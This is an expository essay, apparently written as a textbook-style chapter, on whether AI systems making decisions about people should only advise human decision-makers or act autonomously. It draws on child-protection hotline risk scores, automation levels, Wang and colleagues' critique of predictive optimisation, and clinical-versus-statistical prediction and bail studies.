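# Bounded AI Decision Support and Autonomous Optimisation in Decisions About People

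## Systems that advise and systems that decide

An AI system can inform a person's decision about someone or make the decision itself. A doctor might read a computed estimate of a patient's risk before choosing a treatment, while a benefits program might work out who qualifies and stop everyone else's payments. In bounded use, an AI system answers a limited question for a person who decides, can see what the answer rests on and is free to depart from it. In autonomous optimisation, a system chooses the action that scores best on a stated objective, which is a quantity its builders set it to maximise or minimise, and carries out that action without a person deciding each case. Many real systems lie somewhere between the two. A child-protection hotline illustrates the range well because the same computed number can be used in either arrangement.

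### How a hotline score is made

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year alleging abuse or neglect. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) describe how one large Colorado county handles these calls. Three quarters of the reports come from people who are legally required to report, such as school staff, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers looks up the family's history, discusses the case and agrees on a response. The team sends an investigator to roughly 30% of the reported families. Some of the others get a voluntary service or a lighter kind of visit. The rest are not contacted and often never learn that anyone reported them.

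From November 2020 to March 2022, the county ran a randomised trial in which teams could consult a risk score for some families but not for others. The score was a statistical model's estimate of how likely a child was to be removed from home into foster care within two years of the report. Children in the families whose scores could be consulted later had fewer hospital admissions for injury than children in the other families.

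To build the model, its developers took about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, each for one child named in one report. They attached several hundred facts to each record, mostly about the household's earlier dealings with child protection, and noted whether removal had followed. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which gives every fact *x* a weight *b* and turns the weighted sum into a probability *p*:

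log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. The developers used a variant called the LASSO, which penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. For a related tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, started with 451 variables and ended with 126. When a new report comes in, the program looks up the same facts, computes *p* and converts it into a rank from 1 to 20, with about a twentieth of cases at each rank.

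A rank is easy to misread. In Colorado a score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The risk more than tripled between 15 and 20, and even at 20 removal was slightly less likely than not. The screen displayed these percentages in a corner, but as far as Grimon and Mills could tell, the teams discussed only the 1-to-20 score. The model ranks a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed above a randomly chosen child whom it did not remove about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

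Removal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for serious abuse and neglect, of which no complete record exists. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who built the Allegheny tool, concede that a model of this type may be predicting how the agency responds to a family rather than how much danger the child is in. To check this, they compared scores with hospital records and found that the odds of a later injury visit were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after others. They had already dropped a different proxy, whether someone would report the family again, partly because custody disputes can produce repeated calls about the same issue.

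### From a prediction to a knock on the door

A score of 20 is a prediction. To turn it into a recommendation, someone has to add a rule such as "investigate above 17", and in doing so they make an assumption about what a visit would achieve, which the model never estimated. Grimon and Mills stress that a child's level of risk is different from the benefit of one more investigation. A child at high risk may already have all the help an investigator could arrange, while a child at moderate risk whose situation at home has just worsened may gain a great deal. A decision commits the agency to a response, and an action is the carrying out of that response, such as an investigator visiting the home.

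Software can take over some of these steps and leave the others. Consider the same score in four arrangements.

In the Colorado trial, once someone had read the allegation aloud, a team member could choose to open the tool and read out the score. This was optional, though the teams' notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases that had one. Managers had trained staff on examples where the score should not settle the matter. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and therefore probably a low score. A family with a long history will tend to score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

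In the version of Allegheny County's tool that Vaithianathan and colleagues document, a referral is investigated by default if its score is above 17 and it involves a child aged 16 or younger. A supervisor can override this default (decide to depart from what the system recommends) but must justify doing so in writing. The rule covers 24% of referrals. For another 4%, with low scores and only older children, staff see a recommendation not to investigate. For the remaining 72%, they see the score and have full discretion. The first version of the tool had a similar default, which staff followed 61% of the time, as the county's Department of Human Services reported in 2019 in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

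Neither county had a system that acted by default unless a person vetoed it. Suppose that at eight each morning the program assigned an investigator to every family scoring above 17, and a supervisor had until nine to cancel. The model and the threshold could be exactly Allegheny's, but nobody would have to look at a case for it to go ahead, so it would proceed even if the supervisor was too busy to review it.

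Without the veto, the system acts alone and needs its own objective. One possible objective is to reach as many children on course for removal as the county's investigators can visit. The program would send investigators to the highest-scoring children first, starting with those scored 20, until no staff were left. It could well pass over a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, since the Colorado model does not take the current allegation as an input. Grimon and Mills had no trial arm in which the system decided alone because it was neither legal nor practical.

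### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers were classifying arrangements like these decades before anyone scored families. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always informs the person at level 7, informs them if asked at level 8, and informs them if its own rules require it at level 9. At level 10 the person is not involved. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was a response to the popular idea that a system is either automated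 or not, and that its inventors never meant it as guidance for design.

The hotline shows one reason why a single scale is not enough. The Colorado tool gives only a score and suggests no option, so it barely rises above level 1, even though it does work that used to take staff time. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing a task into four stages, each of which a designer can automate a little or a lot: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. In all four hotline arrangements the software gathers and analyses records, but the arrangements differ in the last two stages.

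| Arrangement | Level on the 1978 scale | Who selects the response | Who sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on request | About 1 | Staff | Staff |
| Recommendation that staff must rebut | 4 to 6, depending on what happens if nobody responds | System proposes, staff settle it | Staff, or the default |
| Action unless vetoed | 6 | System, subject to veto | System |
| Action alone | 7 to 10 | System | System |

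Even in the bottom row, an investigator drives to the house, but this is not bounded use because the investigator is carrying out a choice that no person made. The scale also omits how much effort it takes to disagree. A supervisor who can reject a recommendation with a click may sit at the same level as one who must write a justification, though the second has more reason to let the recommendation stand.

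Human oversight is a person's power and practical ability to understand, check, correct or stop a system's decisions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for it from earlier work: the overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. The supervisor with an hour to cancel the morning's visits has the means, but whether an hour is enough to acquire the knowledge depends on how many cases there are. The Colorado teams were better placed to acquire it, since they could look up nearly everything that went into the model, but they got no explanation of why a particular score was high.

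Staff may also not use their formal freedom to disagree with a system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output and discount evidence against it. If this bias were strong enough, a system that only provides scores on request would in effect make the decisions, without any change to its software. Staff can also err by giving the output too little weight. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. They found that caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and were unlikely to change a decision to match the score.

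### What a designer can limit

A designer controls the system's scope as well as its level of automation, and can narrow the scope in several ways.

One way to bound a tool is to restrict the questions it answers. The Colorado tool estimates only the chance of removal, and it was available only at the morning meeting, not to the investigators who later visited the home. Allegheny uses its tool only for what Pennsylvania calls general protective service referrals, which the county may investigate or dismiss at its own discretion (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

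A designer can also restrict which data a system uses. The Colorado model does not use race, ethnicity or disability, although other facts in the records may be correlated with them. Some data are unavailable for technical reasons. The Colorado model could not have used the text of new allegations because that text never reaches the state's servers. The Allegheny team dropped public-benefit records from the second version of its model because the data had changed since the years used for training.

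The oversight a system needs also depends on what it can do. A program that can only display a number needs less watching than one that can write to the case file or assign staff. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency, which depends on the tools a system has, from autonomy, the extent to which its designers let it run without the user. Limiting one does not limit the other. A program that works unattended all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency, while one with full use of a computer may still have to ask before each step.

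The last question is whether anyone can undo the act. Staff can rerun a score in seconds, but they cannot take back a visit, because the family then knows that somebody reported it. Correcting a wrong decision to stay away depends on somebody making a new report, which reopens the case. Until then, the family cannot appeal the decision because it does not know about it.

### What makes a decision socially complex

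How much these limits matter depends on the decision. They matter less for routing parcels than for decisions about people. A delivery firm wants low cost and prompt delivery, and can put a price on the trade-off between them. It has addresses, weights and road times on file. Parcels do not change their behaviour in response to how they are routed. The dispatcher can also test whether another road is quicker by sending a van that way the next day.

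A socially complex decision differs on all four counts, and the hotline is a clear case. Its goals are in dispute because protecting children conflicts with keeping families together. Laris (2026), in the child-welfare policy newsletter *Weekly Wonk*, treats the swing of policy between these goals as the field's standing cliché. A model that predicts removals cannot settle how many unnecessary investigations are justified to prevent one injury.

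Relevant facts go unrecorded. When the Douglas County caseworkers departed from a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on history and lacked contextual knowledge. These explanations could be rationalisations, a word Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues use, but the complaint recurs elsewhere. In a survey for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), only half the call screeners were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately. Those who doubted it pointed to circumstances it could miss, such as a service that was already helping the family.

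People change their behaviour in response to how these decisions are made. The Allegheny model draws on records of whether family members have used behavioural health services. A parent who knew this might put off seeking treatment, which would make the family's record look better while conditions at home got worse. A teacher who sees that reports of a certain type never lead to a visit may stop making them or word them differently.

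Nobody sees the results of the options not taken. Vaithianathan and colleagues trained and tested their model on the 45,801 child-referrals in the Allegheny data that had led to an investigation, out of 82,211 in total. No one knows what an investigator would have found in the other 36,410. Similarly, once the agency has visited a family, it cannot observe how the child would have fared without the visit. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect of a tool or a policy, but not the effect on an individual child.

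These features vary by decision rather than by sector, and a decision can have them to a greater or lesser degree. For example, a child-protection office plans the order in which its investigators drive to their appointments, which is similar to routing parcels. Deciding which drivers to dismiss is not a routing problem, even when a parcel firm does it.

### Agents that advise, draft and act

The hotline tool does one thing, so it is fairly easy to classify. Agents built on large language models, which take instructions in ordinary language and can use other software, are harder to classify because they can do several things. A single agent could summarise a family's file when a worker asks, draft the team's note, propose a response, and then save the note and assign the investigator.

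Feng and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, defined by the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads, and may have no means of taking control directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs consent or is stuck, and an observer just watches. They run one agent, with the same model and tools, through these roles to show that autonomy is a design choice and does not follow automatically from capability. They recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that calls for expertise. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels for sorting agents by risk and traces them to the undersea scale of 1978.

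An office like the hotline may therefore no longer need to buy a different system to move from advice to decision. The move can happen through a change of settings, or when a worker who asked the agent for a summary on Monday asks it on Friday to file the case. Drafting falls somewhere between advice and decision. A draft note commits nobody, but it selects and orders the facts and usually favours a particular response, so a team that edits it starts from a choice the software has already made.

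## The case for keeping a person in charge of the decision

Defenders of bounded use argue that a decision about a family takes more than a risk estimate. The people who make the decision know things the software is never given. They have to work out what the decision is for, often while making it, and they owe the family reasons that someone can give and defend. Defenders can hold this view and still accept that software computes the family's risk faster than five social workers, and perhaps more accurately.

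### Facts that reach only people

Suppose a school nurse rings the hotline about a bruise and mentions that the mother's new partner moved in last week. The right response depends on facts like this one. Some of them reach the hotline team but not the model, whose inputs are fields in a database. Nobody can add all the missing fields beforehand, because the fact that matters in one family may never come up in another. If this is right, someone who has the extra facts should be free to override the score.

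*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of what a model can miss. Allegheny County's tool may give a child a high score because the family is poor or because someone is abusing the child. It cannot tell the two apart, although material help could relieve the poverty. Two students may have the same predicted chance of dropping out when one is failing and the other is about to move to another city. An algorithm for predicting hospital readmission rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Any doctor on the ward could have explained that this was because doctors had been sending those patients to intensive care.

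This argument weakens as the software gets access to more of the record. A language-model agent can read the notes of the nurse's call, which the Colorado model could not. The argument also does not apply to a reviewer who sees only the screen, because that reviewer has no additional facts to weigh against the score.

### Goals that people settle as they decide

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), the classic text on disputed goals, called problems of social policy "wicked" and contrasted them with the "tame" problems that science had learned to handle. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively. People in a plural society dispute what the public good is, and equity has no objective definition, so a policy cannot be correct or false in the way an answer in chemistry can.

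Autonomous optimisation needs an objective before it can start. If Rittel and Webber are right, there is no agreed objective to give it. Whoever specifies one therefore takes a side, and the system calculates the rest. Defenders of bounded use conclude that someone accountable for that choice should make it openly, while considering the particular case.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, saw the same danger in the way people frame problems for computers. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, he wrote that "whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers" (Weizenbaum, 1972). In bail decisions, for example, once a court has asked which defendants will fail to appear, a model can rank them, and detaining those at the top can seem like the natural next step. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a simple reminder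 of the court date reduces missed appearances. A court can send reminders without ranking defendants, but if it starts from the ranking, it may never consider them.

This argument shows that people should settle the goal, but a legislature could do that once for everybody and leave the individual cases to software. In Wang and colleagues' favourite example, American authorities set priorities for scarce COVID-19 vaccines by category, so no official had to weigh up each patient. Older people came early because they were at greater risk, and health workers came first partly because they had earned it. The public could argue about these categories, and people could work out their own place in the queue.

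The argument for having a person decide each case also assumes that no general rule settles the trade-off well enough for the next family. That is plausible for a hotline but much less so for a vaccine queue. Even Rittel and Webber allow talk of optimal solutions to social problems if someone first imposes "severe qualifications".

### Reasons from someone who can answer questions

An agency that investigates a family or locks someone up owes the people affected a justification. They must be able to ask why the decision was made, offer facts against it and get a reply, so a result alone is not enough. Only someone who understands the grounds for the decision and has the power to change it can take part in that exchange. On this argument, such a person must be in charge of the decision.

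Weizenbaum thought that some programs met part of this requirement. Mathlab, a system for applied mathematics, rested on explicit theory, so a user who doubted a result could identify the mathematics they disagreed with. Many government and military programs were instead patchworks of techniques that programmers had combined until the programs worked. In a passage that Berry (2023) quotes in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum warned that no human would any longer be responsible for "what the machine says", which would leave people with no basis for challenging it.

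Even when a judge makes the decision, a defendant may be unable to find out how a risk score was produced. *Decoding human behavior with big data?* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who denied involvement in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin but pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included a score from COMPAS, a set of risk tools that the company Northpointe sells to criminal courts, which indicated a high risk of reoffending. The court considered the score among other factors and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Northpointe kept its algorithm secret, so Loomis could not examine or challenge its logic.

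Wisconsin's Supreme Court denied Loomis's appeal. It held that courts could use COMPAS if they did so properly, but it did not define proper use. It added that Loomis would have received the same sentence without the score. Although the sentencing judge was free to ignore the score, this was not bounded use, because neither the judge nor Loomis could see what it was based on.

A more ambitious version of the argument would hold even if the software's decisions could be perfectly explained. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that judgment in a democracy should be a form of self-rule, which requires judges who could stand in the place of those they judge. Their model is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts today could be a defendant next year and has reason to think "there but for the grace of God". They conclude that machines,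 however accurate, should not judge people until machines can also be defendants.

In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this reason would hold even if machines became demonstrably better on every measure of results. They also tie it to mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

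Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that reversible roles are a means to other ends, which AI judges might serve differently. If the aim is, for example, to stop judges from imposing penalties they would never accept for themselves, strict limits on penalties might work as well. It is also unclear how far the ideal applies beyond juries. Jurors come from the same public as defendants, whereas a hotline team is a few professionals who may never expect to be investigated themselves.

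Weizenbaum's best-known statement is in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*. Weizenbaum concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments and may sometimes get them right, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The limits on their use are therefore ethical and concern what people ought to hand over. He writes that people do not now know how to make computers wise, so they ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The repeated "now" suggests that the ban could be lifted, though the Social Science Research Council's summary of the book treats it as permanent because computers will always lack compassion and wisdom. A wise computer would meet Weizenbaum's objection as worded, but it would not satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson.

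### "Against Predictive Optimization"

Wang and colleagues criticize what they call predictive optimization, in which machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual and somebody bases a decision about that individual on the prediction. "Optimization" here means that developers fit the model with accuracy as the only goal, not that the system acts alone, as it does in autonomous optimisation. A score that staff weigh among other factors can also qualify, though Wang and colleagues say their criticisms apply less strongly the further a system is from the pure type. Their criticisms therefore cover some tools that defenders of bounded use would accept.

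To find examples, they went through 387 articles, reports and web pages, including the top hundred results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, papers from a large machine-learning conference, and descriptions of data-science contests with prizes above $50,000. They found 47 possible applications and picked eight that were serious, widespread, still in use and well enough documented to assess. The eight were COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, HireVue (hiring), Navigate (students at risk of dropping out), Upstart (loans), Facebook's suicide-risk detector, ImpactPro (extra medical care) and Velogica (life insurance). According to a companion article, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, the team also read over 100 papers on the shortcomings of such tools and selected seven criticisms.

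| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction does not identify a good intervention | The forecast does not show which action would help, and the action may itself change the outcome | Setting higher bail for people with high scores can make them more likely to reoffend |
| The target differs from the goal | The model predicts a proxy | Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests |
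| The training data do not match the people judged | A threshold that suits one population misfires in another | In some places that used the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detained too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Much of what shapes a life is unrecorded or has not happened yet | A simple model with two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had 137 |
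| Error rates differ between groups | Technical fixes cannot equalise every kind of error at once | COMPAS produced more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones |
| People cannot contest the result | Explanations and reviews use up the time the tool was supposed to save | A technical fault distorted some Allegheny scores, and the families had no way to find out |
| People adapt to the score | Those who know how it works can improve their score without changing what it stands for | Defendants can guess the best reply when COMPAS asks whether a hungry person has a right to steal |

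The difference in error rates follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first and 30 in the second will reoffend. A high-risk flag means the same in both groups: 60% of those flagged reoffend, and 20% of the rest do. To match those totals, the model must flag 75 people in the first group and 25 in the second. It therefore flags 30 of the 50 people who will not reoffend in the first group (60%), but only 10 of the 70 in the second (14%). Unless prediction is perfect, developers can close that gap only by giving up something else, such as a flag that means the same in both groups.

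Wang and colleagues also rework an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, who favour machine prediction for such policy problems. In the example, a model predicts which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, and their operations go to others. Passing over the riskiest tenth would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Almost four in five of those passed over would lose their place because of a wrong prediction.

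Wang and colleagues report evidence of all seven flaws in all eight applications, although the evidence is uneven. They rate all the evidence for Velogica as partial, meaning it rests on studies of similar tools or on their own reasoning. They attribute the gaps partly to companies' secrecy. Eight hand-picked cases also cannot show how common the flaws are among the other 39 applications. Wang and colleagues generalise on the grounds that the flaws arise from steps every developer has to take, such as choosing a target and collecting past data. This argument is more persuasive for some flaws than others, because any model needs a target, but how far people can game a score depends on what goes into it.

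They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless shown otherwise. At a minimum, a tool must deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promised. Since these tools tend to fall short, critics should not have to prove harm in each case. The developer, or the agency that wants the tool, should have to explain how it deals with each flaw, and should not go ahead without a good answer. They provide 27 questions to help with this. The need for justification is greatest when a public body imposes a serious burden on people who cannot go elsewhere, and much smaller when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

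The argument does not cover hand-written eligibility rules, which predict nothing. It also excludes essay graders trained on past human marks and policing software that picks districts instead of individuals. Wang and colleagues do not declare any of these legitimate, but judging them would take separate arguments. An agent that reads a file and drafts a recommendation probably falls outside the argument too, unless someone trained it to predict what will happen to the family. As replacements, the paper suggests simpler models with institutional oversight, public categories, lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and reforms that make the resource less scarce. It does not argue for returning cases to an expert's discretion.

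### Design principles for bounded use

Someone who accepts these arguments and still wants to use a system has reason to follow seven principles.

1. Give the system a narrow question. "How likely is removal within two years?" has an answer that someone can later check. "Should we investigate?" also contains the trade-off between protecting children and leaving families alone, which people ought to settle.
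2. Use the output at one stage only. A high score can bring a family more scrutiny, and scrutiny makes removal, the event the model predicts, more likely. An investigator who has not seen the score can make a fresh judgment.
3. Make the inputs visible. Staff who know that a score already reflects a family's history can avoid counting that history twice, and can see what is missing. Katsikopoulos and Canellas suggest a benchmark here: a complex algorithm should be at least as transparent and as accurate as a simple rule of thumb.
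4. Attach no default action to the output. If an investigation goes ahead whenever nobody objects, there may be no one who had a reason for it and could explain it to the family.
5. Leave people free to depart from the output. If staff must justify an override in writing, as in Allegheny, they should have to justify following the recommendation too, because the family is owed reasons either way.
6. Put the decision in the hands of someone who knows things the system does not. That may be the worker who took the call or a nurse who has met the patient. A reviewer with only the score and its inputs has little to add.
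7. Provide a route of appeal. Those affected may know of an error that neither the staff nor the software could spot. Wang and colleagues would give them access to their data, details of the model, and a workable way to get mistakes corrected.

Most of these cost staff time, so an agency that follows them gives up part of the saving that made the software attractive.

### Whether a person does better

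Even if all of this is true, a person may still make worse decisions than the software would. Wang and colleagues openly describe human judgment as noisy and therefore inaccurate, and also as costly, biased and arbitrary.

Most of the seven flaws that Wang and colleagues describe also apply to people. A bail judge has to guess what detention will do to a defendant, and sees a record of arrests instead of a record of crimes. Defendants can rehearse for a judge as easily as for a questionnaire. The arithmetic of false alarms applies to any imperfect forecaster, human or not. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no criminal-justice expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. That result counts against COMPAS, but it does not show that people are good at the task. The clearest advantage of a human judge is the ability to answer questions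 about a decision, though the answers may be rationalisations.

Shifting the burden of proof does not remove the need to compare a system with its alternatives. Wang and colleagues defend the shift by arguing that power always needs justification, but a caseworker's power to send an investigator to someone's home needs it equally. They accept that alternatives matter, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every replacement would cause other serious harms. Researchers have to measure in each setting whether people improve on a system's recommendations. The Colorado trial does not settle this for hotlines, because none of its arms based decisions on the score alone.

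Such measurements can test some of the arguments better than others. If staff hold useful facts that the model lacks, their departures from its score should turn out well on average, and researchers can check whether they do. Measurement helps less when people disagree about the goal, because they will not accept the same test of success. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument does not depend on people being more accurate. But if a system at a hotline would miss fewer children in danger, keeping people in charge for the sake of self-rule would mean that some children came to harm who could have been protected, and anyone who holds this view has to justify that.

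## The case for letting the system decide

Supporters of autonomous optimisation argue that if experts predict less accurately than a formula, and disagree with each other about similar cases, letting them override it will on average make decisions worse for the patients, defendants and families concerned. They also argue that the public can debate a goal written into a program, but not a judge's private leanings. The first argument has much more evidence behind it, though most of that evidence is about prediction, which is only part of a decision.

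### Formulas against experts

In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) trace the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders paroled from Illinois prisons. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many favoured success. Three prison psychiatrists, who also gave their opinions, were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

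In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only a student's aptitude-test score and high-school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted about as well as the equation for women and less well for men. Their extra information didn't make them more accurate than the equation, which counts against the argument by defenders of bounded use that people should decide because they know things the software doesn't.

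The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such studies in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In "clinical" prediction an expert weighs the facts in their head, while "statistical" prediction combines them with a fixed rule, so the same facts always give the same answer. The rule did at least as well as the experts in all but one study, and a later correction turned that exception into a tie.

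Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), repeated the exercise with 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on subjects from diagnosis to parole violations. They included a study only if the experts had at least the information used in the rule, and in most of the studies the experts had more. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the rule was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. On average, the rule was about 10% more accurate. The experts' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the rule, and the eight studies in which they did better had nothing obvious in common.

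Nearly half the studies found a tie, so together they don't show that experts usually do worse. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the rule's favour because a rule is generally cheaper. Meehl estimated that deciding in a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

They also reject using both methods as a compromise. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school must still either admit or refuse the applicant, so it has to choose between the forecasts. On this evidence, it should usually choose the equation's. The philosophers Bishop and Trout say more bluntly that experts would sometimes do better to hand their caseload to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and then do what the child says.

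Experts can still contribute what they notice. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, Wittman built a scale from 30 ratings, many of them impressions of the kind psychiatric staff routinely formed. Based on figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for roughly 81% of 343 patients, while the staff's overall prognosis was correct for about 45%. A school nurse's remark about a mother's new partner could enter a formula in the same way if someone had recorded enough similar remarks to learn what they predict. This wouldn't work for a fact that comes up once in ten years, because nobody will have recorded enough cases.

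These comparisons also needed an outcome, such as a grade or a parole violation, that could show who was right. Hotline teams have no such agreed outcome. Grove and Meehl answer the complaint that professionals want to change behaviour, not merely predict it, by saying that choosing an intervention always relies on a prediction of its effects. That is true, but a risk score like the hotline's doesn't predict what an intervention will do.

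### Disagreement between judges

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. The economist Mullainathan sees it throughout criminal justice, where different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently and a single judge treats cases differently from day to day. When people estimate a number, their error splits neatly into two parts:

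mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. Suppose a type of defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. Half the judges in a courthouse put it at 10% and half at 50%. Their average is correct, so their bias is zero, but the errors don't cancel out for a defendant who meets only one judge. Each judge is 20 points off, and the mean squared error is 400. A formula that always answers 40% is always wrong, with a bias of 10 points, but it has no noise and its mean squared error is 100. It is therefore a better guide than a randomly chosen judge.

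*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on asylum and immigration cases in which judges differed enormously in their decisions, even though they received their cases at random. Some judges also seem to commit the gambler's fallacy, becoming more likely to decide a case one way when they have just decided the previous one the other way.

However, variation between judges isn't always noise, because a strict judge and a lenient one may agree about a defendant's risk but disagree about how much risk justifies jail. A program also isn't the only way to reduce noise. In the courthouse above, averaging the estimates of four judges chosen at random would also bring the expected error down to 100, though it would take four times as much of the judges' time. And a consistent program repeats any mistake it contains in every similar case, so a model that wrongly rates patients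 with asthma as low risk will do so for all of them.

### The bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried to measure the harm caused by human error in New York City's bail courts. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under the law, judges were supposed to consider only the defendant's risk of misconduct before trial, not the punishment the person deserved. The researchers trained a model to predict misconduct, mainly failure to appear in court, from recorded facts such as the current charge and criminal history. The model used gradient boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then asked what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

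Nobody knows how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. The behaviour of released defendants who look the same on paper can be a misleading substitute. A judge may have jailed one of two similar defendants for a reason that wasn't in the data, such as a gang tattoo, and that defendant may have been riskier. A model that released both would then do worse in court than in the simulation.

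The courts assigned cases to judges at random, which solves part of this problem because lenient and strict judges saw similar mixes of defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80 of another 100, and 15 miss court. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge has prevented about three missed appearances.

The researchers can now remove the ten defendants the model ranks as riskiest from the 90 the lenient judge released. They know how all 90 behaved, so they don't have to guess any outcomes. If seven of those ten missed court, 11 of the remaining 80 did so, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80. Following the model's ranking would then jail as many people as the strict judge did and prevent more than twice as many missed appearances.

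This method works only where the model would jail someone whom a lenient judge released. It can't show how defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed would have behaved if released. For those defendants, the researchers ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much riskier the defendants were than their records suggested.

In the simulations, the model could cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

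In the same study, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants across the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. Judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the current charge was serious. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, reduced crime by more than the judges did. It copied the judges' general habits, including their mistakes, so its advantage probably came from applying those habits consistently.

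### Judges' aims and judges' mistakes

A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have judged the risk correctly but wanted to save the defendant's job, an aim that a count of missed court dates leaves out. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law narrows what judges may consider, and they found that the gains remained when they allowed for judges' possible concern about employment and marriage. Judges could still have had other aims.

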